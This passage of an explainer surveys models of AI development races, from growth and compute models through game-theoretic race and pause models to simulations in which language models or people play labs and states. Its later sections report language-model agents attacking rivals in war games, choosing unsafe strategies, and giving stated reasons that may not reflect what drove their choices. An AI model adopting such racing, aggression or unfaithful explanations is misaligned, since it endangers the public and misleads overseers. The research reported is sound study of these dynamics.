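where I is investment, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and δ is depreciation, about 30 percent a year. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more, since chip factories take around two years to build.

Effective compute goes partly to training AI systems and partly to running them. Better-trained systems can do more kinds of work, and running more copies supplies more "digital workers" for each kind. Output rises, and the planner spends some of it on more chips and research, which creates a reinforcing loop through the whole economy.

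The loop inside the lab is missing, however. GATE's equation for software progress has the same form as Kwa's, but with money in place of researchers and computing power:

(dS/dt)/S = θ × S^(−φ) × M^λ

In GATE, M is spending on software research, φ plays the same role as Kwa's β, and θ and λ determine how much progress the spending produces. Better AI can raise M by making the world richer, but it doesn't make each research dollar more productive. Epoch AI argues that money is a flexible measure because it covers both human and AI researchers. But if AI speeds up research long before it transforms the rest of the economy, GATE will show the speedup too late.

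*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, as broader in scope, covering hardware research, spending on computing power and the effects of partial automation.

GATE also uses a different automation curve, in which the share of tasks automated rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from a starting level to full automation. The user chooses the distance between the two ends. If it is four orders of magnitude and almost nothing is automated at the start, each tenfold increase in compute automates another quarter of all tasks, and going from 90 to 99 percent takes only a 2.3-fold increase. The same step takes about a 930-fold increase on Kwa's S-curve with a mid-range value of v. Since the last few tasks hold back everything else, much of the difference between an abrupt and a gradual transition comes from the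 shape of this curve.

Users can also choose what happens to displaced workers. By default they all move to tasks that AI can't yet do, as researchers do in Kwa's model, but users can instead assume that none of them can move. With 99 percent automation, unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, and ρ again at −2, total effective labour rises 1,000-fold if everyone moves and 10-fold if nobody does. Inside an AI lab, the equivalent question is whether programmers who no longer write code can do the work that AI still does badly.

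| | Kwa's model | AI Futures Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Input: a fixed schedule | Input: a fixed schedule | Responds to investment |
| Investment | Implicit in the schedule | Implicit in the schedule | Responds to output and expected returns |
| Human researchers | Input: a fixed schedule | Input: a fixed schedule | Absent: money stands in for them |
| Software efficiency | Responds to research | Responds to research | Responds to spending |
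| What AI improves | Research labour | Coding labour and research taste | Ordinary production |
| Highest share automated | Approaches 100% | Reaches 100% | Reaches 100% |

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model use a fixed schedule for chip purchases. If AI revenue collapsed in 2028, real investors would probably buy fewer chips, but investors in these models would go on buying as planned. GATE's planner does react, though with unrealistic foresight, since in the basic version it knows the entire future path of automation. An optional extension makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall, which usually reduces investment until the evidence comes in.

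### What these equations leave out

None of these models includes rivals. Kwa and the AI Futures Project model the leading edge of AI, and GATE has one planner for the whole world. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE cannot show how competition would affect a firm's decision to delay or rush the release of a new capability. A modeller could give each lab its own copy of Kwa's equations, but would still need a rule for how a lab's spending changes when a competitor pulls ahead.

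These models also leave out deliberate slowdowns. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people slow it down on purpose. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects governments to intervene should therefore expect later dates. A GATE user can cap the size of training runs, but no event in the model, such as an accident, can cause a government to impose the cap.

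New technical paradigms are hard to include because all three models represent algorithmic progress as smooth growth in one multiplier. GATE does not distinguish between a new method that achieves existing abilities with less computing power and one that makes possible something no amount of computing power could achieve before. Kwa points out that developers have already found several ways to turn resources into performance, including larger training runs, reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use, and that even one or two more could keep progress going. A modeller could add random jumps in S, but there are few past cases to use in estimating their size and frequency.

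Using effective compute as the only measure of capability also hides how unevenly AI performs across tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that using training compute as a proxy for capability "seems increasingly fraught". The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that AI does much worse on messy research work inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. If Naam is right, a model that infers the automated share of research from benchmark scores will overestimate it.

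The order in which an AI gains abilities may matter more for existential risk than their average level. An AI that can break into computer networks but can't do useful safety research is more dangerous than one with the opposite strengths, even though both could have the same effective compute. To represent this difference, a model needs at least two capability stocks, one that increases the hazard and one that adds to safety knowledge. Each stock needs its own S-curve, and modellers have little data to fit even one.

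## Representing competition between developers

To represent competition, a modeller needs a rule for how much safety a developer gives up when a rival is close. The three-lab example assumed one. Race models instead derive it from what a developer gains by winning. They differ a good deal in the value they assign to losing, which causes many of the differences in their results.

### Skill, safety and enmity

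The best-known race model is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − q, where q is the winner's safety level.

A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is enmity. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. Its expected payoff is

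P(win) × q + (1 − e) × P(lose) × q′

where q′ is the average safety level of a winning rival.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, then in equilibrium every team chooses the safety level q = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. More teams (n) or more enmity (e) lowers safety. A wider range of skill (μ) raises safety, because cutting it is less likely to change who wins. The table gives the chance of disaster with μ = 1 and full enmity.

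| Teams | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own skill | Each knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. When two teams each know only their own skill, a team of skill c chooses a safety level of c/2, and only a team with the highest possible skill is as careful as a team that knows neither skill level. If the teams also know each other's skill, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, so a race between evenly matched teams is almost certain to end in disaster.

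Enmity matters less when teams know their own skill. Halving enmity eliminates the risk for two teams that know neither team's skill, but lowers it only from 67 to 56 percent for two teams that each know their own.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes from this model that cutting safety can be rational for each team even when the result is a high risk of a calamity in which nobody wins. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that firms in this kind of model make their decisions once and for all, so no team can react to what another does during the race.

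### A race in steps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) divide the race into W development steps. At each step a developer is either safe or unsafe. Safety costs c per step, and skipping it multiplies a developer's speed by s, so an unsafe developer finishes in W/s steps. The winner gets a large prize B, which the developers share if they finish together. At every step, the developers also divide a market income of b in proportion to their speed.

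A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. The probability is proportionally lower if it is unsafe only some of the time. An unsafe developer also has a probability p_fo of being found out at each step, and if it is, it earns no market income for that step. The average payoffs per step to a developer that is always safe or always unsafe are as follows.

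| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) b/(s + 1) + p_fo b − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_r) [sB/W + (1 − p_fo) sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p_r) [sB/2W + (1 − p_fo²) b/2] |

Han and colleagues call a race short if the prize per step, B/W, is much larger than b. One of their short races has W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, p_fo = 0.5 and s = 1.5. With a 60 percent chance of disaster, the payoffs come to:

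| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma: two unsafe developers get 30.6 each when they could have had 51.

The developers don't calculate this, however. They belong to a population of 100 and copy one another. A developer with average payoff f_A compares itself with another whose payoff is f_B, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

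1/(1 + exp(−β (f_B − f_A)))

where β, here 0.1, sets how strongly success attracts imitators. One unsafe developer among 99 safe ones earns about 10 more than they do, so a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one copies it 73 percent of the time. When half the population is unsafe, the unsafe developers earn about 46 and the safe ones 26. Both groups are worse off than everyone was at the start, but the gap between them has grown, so unsafe conduct goes on spreading. Occasionally a developer also tries a strategy at random, so the population never freezes for good.

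### When safety is better but doesn't spread

In a short race, two formulas summarise the outcome. Everyone being safe pays better than everyone being unsafe if

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Safety spreads more easily than unsafe conduct only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

Both thresholds follow from the payoff table when b and c are small enough to ignore. In units of B/W, two safe developers get 1/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − p_r)s/2 each. The lower threshold is where these payoffs are equal. The upper threshold is where safe and unsafe developers earn the same on average in an evenly mixed population, since the strategy with the higher payoff there spreads more easily. In that population, a safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets (1 − p_r)s against a safe rival and (1 − p_r)s/2 against an unsafe one.

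With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Unsafe development spreads and is better for the group below 33 percent, as is the case for safe development above 78 percent. Between the thresholds, safe development is better for the group but unsafe development spreads, so Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed in this range and could do harm outside it. Later versions of the model add sanctions and voluntary pledges.

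The middle range contains two problems. Up to 67 percent, a developer does better by being unsafe, even against a safe rival. From 67 to 78 percent, a developer does best by matching its rival, so an entirely safe population would stay safe, though in a mixed population unsafe conduct spreads more easily than safe conduct. A regulator has to keep intervening in the first case, while in the second it might be enough to get everyone to switch to safe conduct once.

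"Collectively" here means for the developers, and the payoff table leaves out effects on the public. Han and colleagues would let unsafe development go ahead in a range that includes a 30 percent chance of disaster. That may be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but it can't be if the disaster is human extinction, so anyone applying these thresholds to existential risk has to change the payoffs.

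Han and colleagues partly address this with a version of their model in which a disaster also takes away some or all of the safe rival's earnings. The thresholds for short races don't change, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. Coming second is therefore about as bad for a developer as a catastrophe, as it is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model at full enmity.

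The results change if extinction is worse than losing. Suppose a disaster lowers each developer's payoff by an extra 100 per step, equal to the prize, and is equally likely whether one of them is unsafe or both are. With s = 1.5, the range in which safety is better but doesn't spread moves from 33–78 percent to 14–54 percent. The extra loss discourages a developer from being unsafe when its rival is safe. It doesn't affect the choice when the rival is unsafe, because the developer then faces the same risk of that loss either way.

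### More developers, longer races and networks

With N developers in each race, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s and the upper one becomes

1 − 1/(N H s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

For s = 1.5, it rises from 78 percent with two developers to 88 with three and 94 with five. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy that is safe in the first step and then copies its rival's previous move. This doesn't help in a short race, because the unsafe rival is already one step ahead by the time the conditional developer reacts, and finishing one step ahead is enough to take the whole prize.

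In a race of a million steps, the prize is too distant to matter, and the conditional strategy does much better. If nobody monitors the developers and b and c are as before, being unsafe is collectively better when the probability of disaster is below 50 percent, but the conditional strategy spreads from 25 percent upwards. For cases between these two thresholds, Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage more risk-taking. However, the gap between the thresholds depends on a questionable detail of the payoffs. Against an unsafe rival, the conditional developer is itself unsafe from the second step on, but its payoff isn't reduced for the risk of disaster. If it bears the same risk as its rival, the conditional strategy spreads only from 50 percent upwards, and the gap closes. The gap also closes in their version with a fully shared disaster.

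In the models described so far, any developer could race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses an agent-based simulation to run the same race on networks of up to 1,024 developers. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. When developers are placed on a square grid and compete only with their four nearest neighbours, the results hardly change from those where any developer can race any other. Increasing the number of neighbours to eight also makes little difference.

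The results do change on scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe conduct becomes less common in both short and long races, at almost all the settings tested, and less common still if a developer's rivals also tend to compete with one another. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that unequal connections reduce the need for regulation, and that regulators might influence the whole population by focusing on a small minority of developers.

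That is plausible for the wider AI industry, where thousands of firms compete in overlapping markets. But the few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, and Cimpeanu and colleagues found no improvement in a network where everyone is connected to everyone.

Modelling developers as imitators raises a further difficulty, because they can learn by copying only if there are many races and they survive to compare results. Firms may well pick up habits this way over successive product launches and carry them into a decisive race. But a race that ends in extinction happens only once and leaves no one to learn from it, so modellers of that race need to represent developers as looking ahead.

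### How the number of firms affects risk

Several recent papers mathematically solve models of races between forward-looking firms. Their results are useful tests for a simulation, which should either reproduce them or differ for a reason the modeller can identify.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk of doom. In both older models, more competitors make a race more dangerous, so a simulation that finds the opposite needs a good explanation.

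Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below that size, but above it they race even though they expect a loss. UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, explains that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. With few competitors, extra resources may make the race safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Han's race model can't show any of this because its developers have no budget to divide. Anyone using a simulation with budgets to judge limits on computing power should first run it with few firms and with many.

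UChicago Harris also reports that if one firm credibly commits to going slower and more safely, its rivals should slow down too. In Han's short race, the opposite holds when the probability of disaster is below 67 percent, because an opponent that is sure to be safe is the easiest to beat. Developers in that race have only two speeds, and the faster developer takes the whole prize. If firms can choose intermediate speeds, a slower rival lets them spend more on safety without falling behind. A modeller who lets labs be only careful or careless may therefore unintentionally rule out the benefits of commitment.

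### When the catastrophe cancels out

One might expect a big enough catastrophe to stop any race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if everyone suffers equally. Two players decide when to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and goes safely with probability π. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. If the loser of the race gets no share of V, the payoffs are

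Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in the payoffs from both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region, because players in it deploy despite expecting a loss.

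With I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 10, players deploy once V reaches 1.25, although they expect a loss until it reaches 3.75. If D is 100, they still deploy at 1.25 but expect a loss until V reaches 26.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss.

A player has more reason to deploy early if it believes its rival is less likely to deploy safely. If it puts the probability of safe deployment at 0.8 for itself and 0.7 for its rival, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of its decision. At D = 5 the player then deploys once V reaches 0.63 instead of 1.25, and at D = 10 it deploys at any value of V. The developers most worried about catastrophe could therefore deploy soonest, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors.

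All of this depends on Tan's follower payoff, which assumes that if a player waits, the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. If there is even a small chance that the rival also holds back, the size of the catastrophe affects the decision again. Suppose that chance is 10 percent, and that nothing happens if both wait. The player then deploys only once V exceeds (I + 0.1(1 − π)D)/π, which raises the threshold from 1.25 to 3.75 when D is 100, and to 26.25 when D is 1,000.

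Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't launch a first strike survives if its opponent doesn't launch one either, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the different result to timing, because the players in that model choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already in it. In a simulation, the modeller can represent this difference with a parameter for the chance that someone else deploys if a given lab waits, and vary it.

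### Pausing when rivals can hide their progress

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

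The outcome depends on the hazard a firm would face by racing ahead of safety. This hazard can rise as the gap widens, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it to an equivalent constant rate. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other advance no faster than safety does, provided they aren't already too far above the threshold. If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between the two values, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, that middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

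In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each lab expects its rival to do. If simulated labs start by racing and adapt gradually, they might race in every run and never reach the other equilibrium. A modeller should therefore also start some runs with every lab pacing.

In this model, unlike Tan's, the size of the danger affects behaviour, because a pause by the leader reduces the danger at least until the follower catches up. The follower may then pause as well. A firm that is behind can't reduce the danger by slowing down, and Tan assumes something similar for everyone.

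Pacing also requires each firm to know what the other is doing. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, before a rival can see a new capability. A firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can race unseen for time L and build a lead of L(1 − g). In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

The longest tolerable delay depends heavily on the hazard. This example uses the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard whenever capability is above the safety threshold. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing holds with a delay of up to 0.09 units of time. At 0.9, it holds with a delay of up to 0.61, about seven times as long, because cheating is more dangerous for the cheater. The unit of time is abstract, so these delays can't be converted to months, but the comparison suggests that rivals need the best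 information about each other when the danger seems moderate.

Whether information about rivals makes a race more dangerous depends on what developers learn and whether they can still respond to it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are before making a single choice, which helps them calculate how much safety to sacrifice. Cheating becomes less attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms learn what their rivals are doing and can still respond. To show both effects, a simulation needs separate variables for a lab's internal capability, its public capability and its current speed.

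A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), suggests that even information about conduct can backfire. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* models firms in that position. A firm that stops cannot restart, and the hazard comes from advancing the technology, not from using it.

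If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by the point where the chance of disaster from another step exceeds the percentage by which that step would raise a firm's profits if its rival stood still. If news of a stop travels very slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to keep going whatever happens, every equilibrium has this outcome. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up the news somewhat can make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

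### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a conditional strategy that sets out when the company will develop more dangerous AI. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the version in force from 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that holding back wouldn't help anyone if rival labs kept advancing.

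As a decision rule for an agent, this might be to pause if safeguards are inadequate and the lead is more than m months, and otherwise to continue. The modeller has to choose m, because "significant" doesn't specify a number. If m is 6, a lab with a 12-month lead can pause for 6 months before its lead shrinks to the threshold, while a lab with a 5-month lead doesn't pause. If every lab follows the rule, none pauses in a close race, however poor the safeguards are, and close races are the most dangerous ones in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

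Most of these models can't represent the rule without changes.

| Model | What a developer can respond to | Can it represent the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Skill, before a single choice | Partly: a leader can spend its lead on safety, but can't pause and resume |
| Han and colleagues | The rival's previous move | Only with an added count of steps completed |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues | Nothing | No: each developer keeps to one type of conduct throughout a race |
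| Tan | The current value of AGI | No: the game ends when someone deploys |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both firms' capabilities and the safety threshold | Yes |
| The three-lab simulation | Last month's gap | Yes, with a rule for pausing and a measure of safeguards |

Fudenberg and Koh's model can represent the rule, but at intermediate risk the leader's equilibrium strategy is close to the opposite. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold and the other values as before, a leader exactly at the threshold slows down in the pacing equilibrium if its lead is less than 0.29 units of capability and races on if its lead is larger. Slowing down benefits the leader mainly once the rival catches up and both start pacing. A rival that is far behind takes too long to catch up, and the leader loses growth in the meantime.

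Kaplan assumes a rival that would keep racing after it caught up. Against such a rival, a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model that cared only about its own profits wouldn't slow down at all at this level of risk. So profit alone doesn't lead a firm to Anthropic's rule under either assumption about the rival. The rule makes more sense for a developer that also counts the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, or one that can use the pause to speed up safety research. A modeller who wants labs to choose the rule for themselves has to add one of these motives, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't count that harm and safety research in their model advances at a fixed rate.

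Hidden progress can also make a lab misapply this rule. Suppose a lab with a true lead of 5 months compares its own internal models with a rival's public ones, which are 4 months behind what the rival has in-house. It sees a lead of 9 months and pauses for 3, until the apparent lead is down to the required 6. Its true lead is then 2 months, and under its own rule it shouldn't have paused. A lab that knows about the delay might subtract 4 months from every lead it sees. If it doesn't know how long the delay is, it might subtract more to be safe, and then it will almost never pause.

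## Using language models or people as the decision-makers

A modeller can let a person or a language model choose each agent's actions instead of writing a rule. A rule such as "pause if the lead exceeds six months" covers only the moves its author thought of, so a lab that follows it can't offer a rival a deal, lie about a training run or ask its government for help. Even when people or language models make the choices, the modeller has to decide what the players know, what they can do and what happens as a result.

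### One turn of a simulation

A program or a human facilitator tracks the state of the world, such as each lab's chips and money. At the start of a turn, every player gets a briefing on its role, the rules and recent events, which a language model receives as a prompt. The players then choose their actions, usually without seeing one another's choices, and the program or facilitator works out the consequences and updates the state.

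One published proof of concept uses language models to simulate the United States, China and four AI companies. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year and begins with growth in each country's computing power and sometimes a scheduled shock, such as new tariffs on hardware. Each company then proposes, with its reasoning, up to two actions from a list of seven, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or reducing a competitor's influence. A jury of three language models checks that the proposals obey the rules, and the program carries them out. Other juries then score the companies and the world, and adjust the two countries' values, such as their tolerance for risk.

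Dozens of these simulations have been run, but each covered only three years, and the companies always told the truth about their actions. The seven actions available to companies don't include safety research or a binding agreement, and the model has no variable for the chance of a catastrophe. A jury of Claude, GPT and Gemini, which were also players, judged the world more prosperous when companies exchanged messages. The scoring formula strongly affected how the companies behaved. They pursued computing power and money when it gave more weight to resources, and held back when it gave more weight to good conduct. So the simulation can't yet show how hard real companies would compete.

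### People in the roles: Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which people act out a race to advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, report on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. In at least 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

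The players form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team describes two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among projects, and it can keep either of these secret. The facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a roll usually determines whether it is safe.

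When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Those close to the most advanced AI tended to neglect safety until the last moment or try to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it finishing. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly told the team about to deploy that it could wait, but no team delayed because of safety concerns. The games that went well usually involved cooperation between states or a pause at an earlier stage.

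Some of these outcomes follow partly from the rules. The designers made companies outpace governments unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments were usually too slow. When several teams deploy, each rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If three systems each had a 70 percent chance of being safe, all three would be safe only 34 percent of the time. The analysis also omits games with a later feature, a "policy tree" based on AI governance research, which might have helped governments.

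The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then analysed their own recollections. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Gruetzemacher, told the 12 players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. He later warned them that catastrophe was only a matter of time unless they worked together, but they kept racing and the game ended in human extinction. The roles and the conditions for winning may have led the players to compete, but Gruetzemacher didn't talk them into it.

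The players were mostly American and European, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the Chinese government team was usually more responsible and predictable than the American one. This difference may reflect Western players' ideas about China more than how its government would behave.

### Changing one feature at a time

Language models make it much cheaper to repeat a game under different conditions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) ran 320 games with four models. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as any agent attacks. The outcomes have the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as the betrayal.

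In the basic version, two agents play for up to ten periods without knowing when the game will end. The other versions add a third agent, tell the agents there are exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages. The table gives the share of games that ended in war, with 20 games for each model in each version.

| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
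| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

Chupilkin concludes that the models respond to these changes much as theories of international relations predict. But the timing of the wars suggests a different explanation for the effect of messages. Agents could read messages only from the second period on, yet the number of first-period wars had already fallen from 51 to 33. Only one war in the version with messages began later. The reduction therefore came almost entirely from knowing that messages were possible, not from what the agents wrote.

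Adding a third agent raises the war rate partly because there is one more potential attacker. If each agent attacked independently and as often as in the basic version, this alone would raise the overall rate from 65 to about 71 percent. Most of the remaining 10 points come from Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic version.

When the last period was known in advance, many agents used backward induction, the textbook argument that cooperation makes no sense in the last period, therefore makes none in the one before, and so on back to the first. Gemini's output included an explicit plan to use this method. The models' training data almost certainly contains the argument many times, so the result is weak evidence that the theory describes anyone else's behavior.

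Knowing when the game would end may also help explain why no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting meant giving up the chance to win and there was no later turn in which they could benefit from caution. A real lab that postpones a launch will usually still be operating the following month.

### Whether the models understand the race

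Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven language models on a version of Han and colleagues' race, again with unsafe companies moving 1.5 times as fast. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The prize is 100, split if the companies tie. Only a winner can lose everything, and the probability of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which it was unsafe.

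Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe. The payoffs in the game then give these averages:

| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 |
| Always unsafe | 49 |
| Unsafe in one round only | 103 |

Playing one unsafe round is enough to win by half a step, at a risk of only 7 percent. To work this out, a player has to track who is ahead and calculate expected payoffs. Pham and colleagues found that a model could recall the rules well and still do both of these poorly.

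Giving the language models correct arithmetic could change their later choices, as could changing the answer format without changing the game. Models that acted unsafely about equally often also differed in how they reacted to a rival's moves and to being behind. A modeller who compared only how often the models acted unsafely might swap one for another without realising that this had changed the race.

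### Comparing models with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with groups of graduate students in four simulated crises, including one over Taiwan and one in the Arctic. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options. The models received the same background material and menus, and chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second.

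Random choices from menus of that size would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. So the better models clearly beat guessing in the first round, but it's doubtful that any did in the second. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops. However, the students discussed the results of the first round before starting the second, while the published prompt asks a single model to decide for every actor in both rounds at once, so the model gets no first-round results and has nobody to negotiate with. It would also help to know how often two groups of students in the same role agree, since 54 percent might be close to the best possible score.

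The models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation, and rarely an adversarial contest for power. However, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. A modeller therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that language models are always too peaceful or always too warlike.

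Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Of nine models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and it reproduced the early fall and later levelling-off of cooperation. But the simulated players were too alike; on a regular grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.069, compared with 0.170 for people. The simulated players also reacted differently from people to what their neighbours had just done.

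This lack of variety would be a serious flaw in a model of an AI race. In the three-lab example, 97 percent of the initial danger came from the one careless lab. A simulation could get the average level of safety right and still include no lab like that one. The problem may be worse with newer models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises research in which models become more deterministic as they become more capable.

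### What a modeller gains and loses

The main advantage of using language models or people is that they can think of moves the modeller didn't. In Chupilkin's game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side should attack without announcing it one round ahead. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery wrote their own laws as short computer programs and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted without anyone starving in 75 percent of runs, compared with 52.5 percent when the agents couldn't make laws. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a simulation of AI governance, such agents might draft a treaty or find a loophole in one.

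In Rehm's experiments, agents' decisions also depended heavily on wording. One sentence of framing could change the rate at which agents approved their own removal from the community from 2.5 to 91 percent. Agents voted for one expulsion law 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the member to be expelled, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Models with written rules can be sensitive too, but a modeller can vary a threshold from one month to twelve and plot the results. The prompts that describe the same situation don't form a comparable range to test.

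A language model also has no explicit decision rule to inspect. Its stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, and Chupilkin treats them as generated text rather than direct access to a mind. Other researchers may be unable to repeat the experiment if the company that runs the model withdraws or changes it.

It is also hard to estimate how often rare outcomes occur. Sonnet's record of no wars in 20 basic games is compatible with a true war rate of up to about 14 percent. More runs would narrow that range, but games with human players are much harder to repeat. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours.

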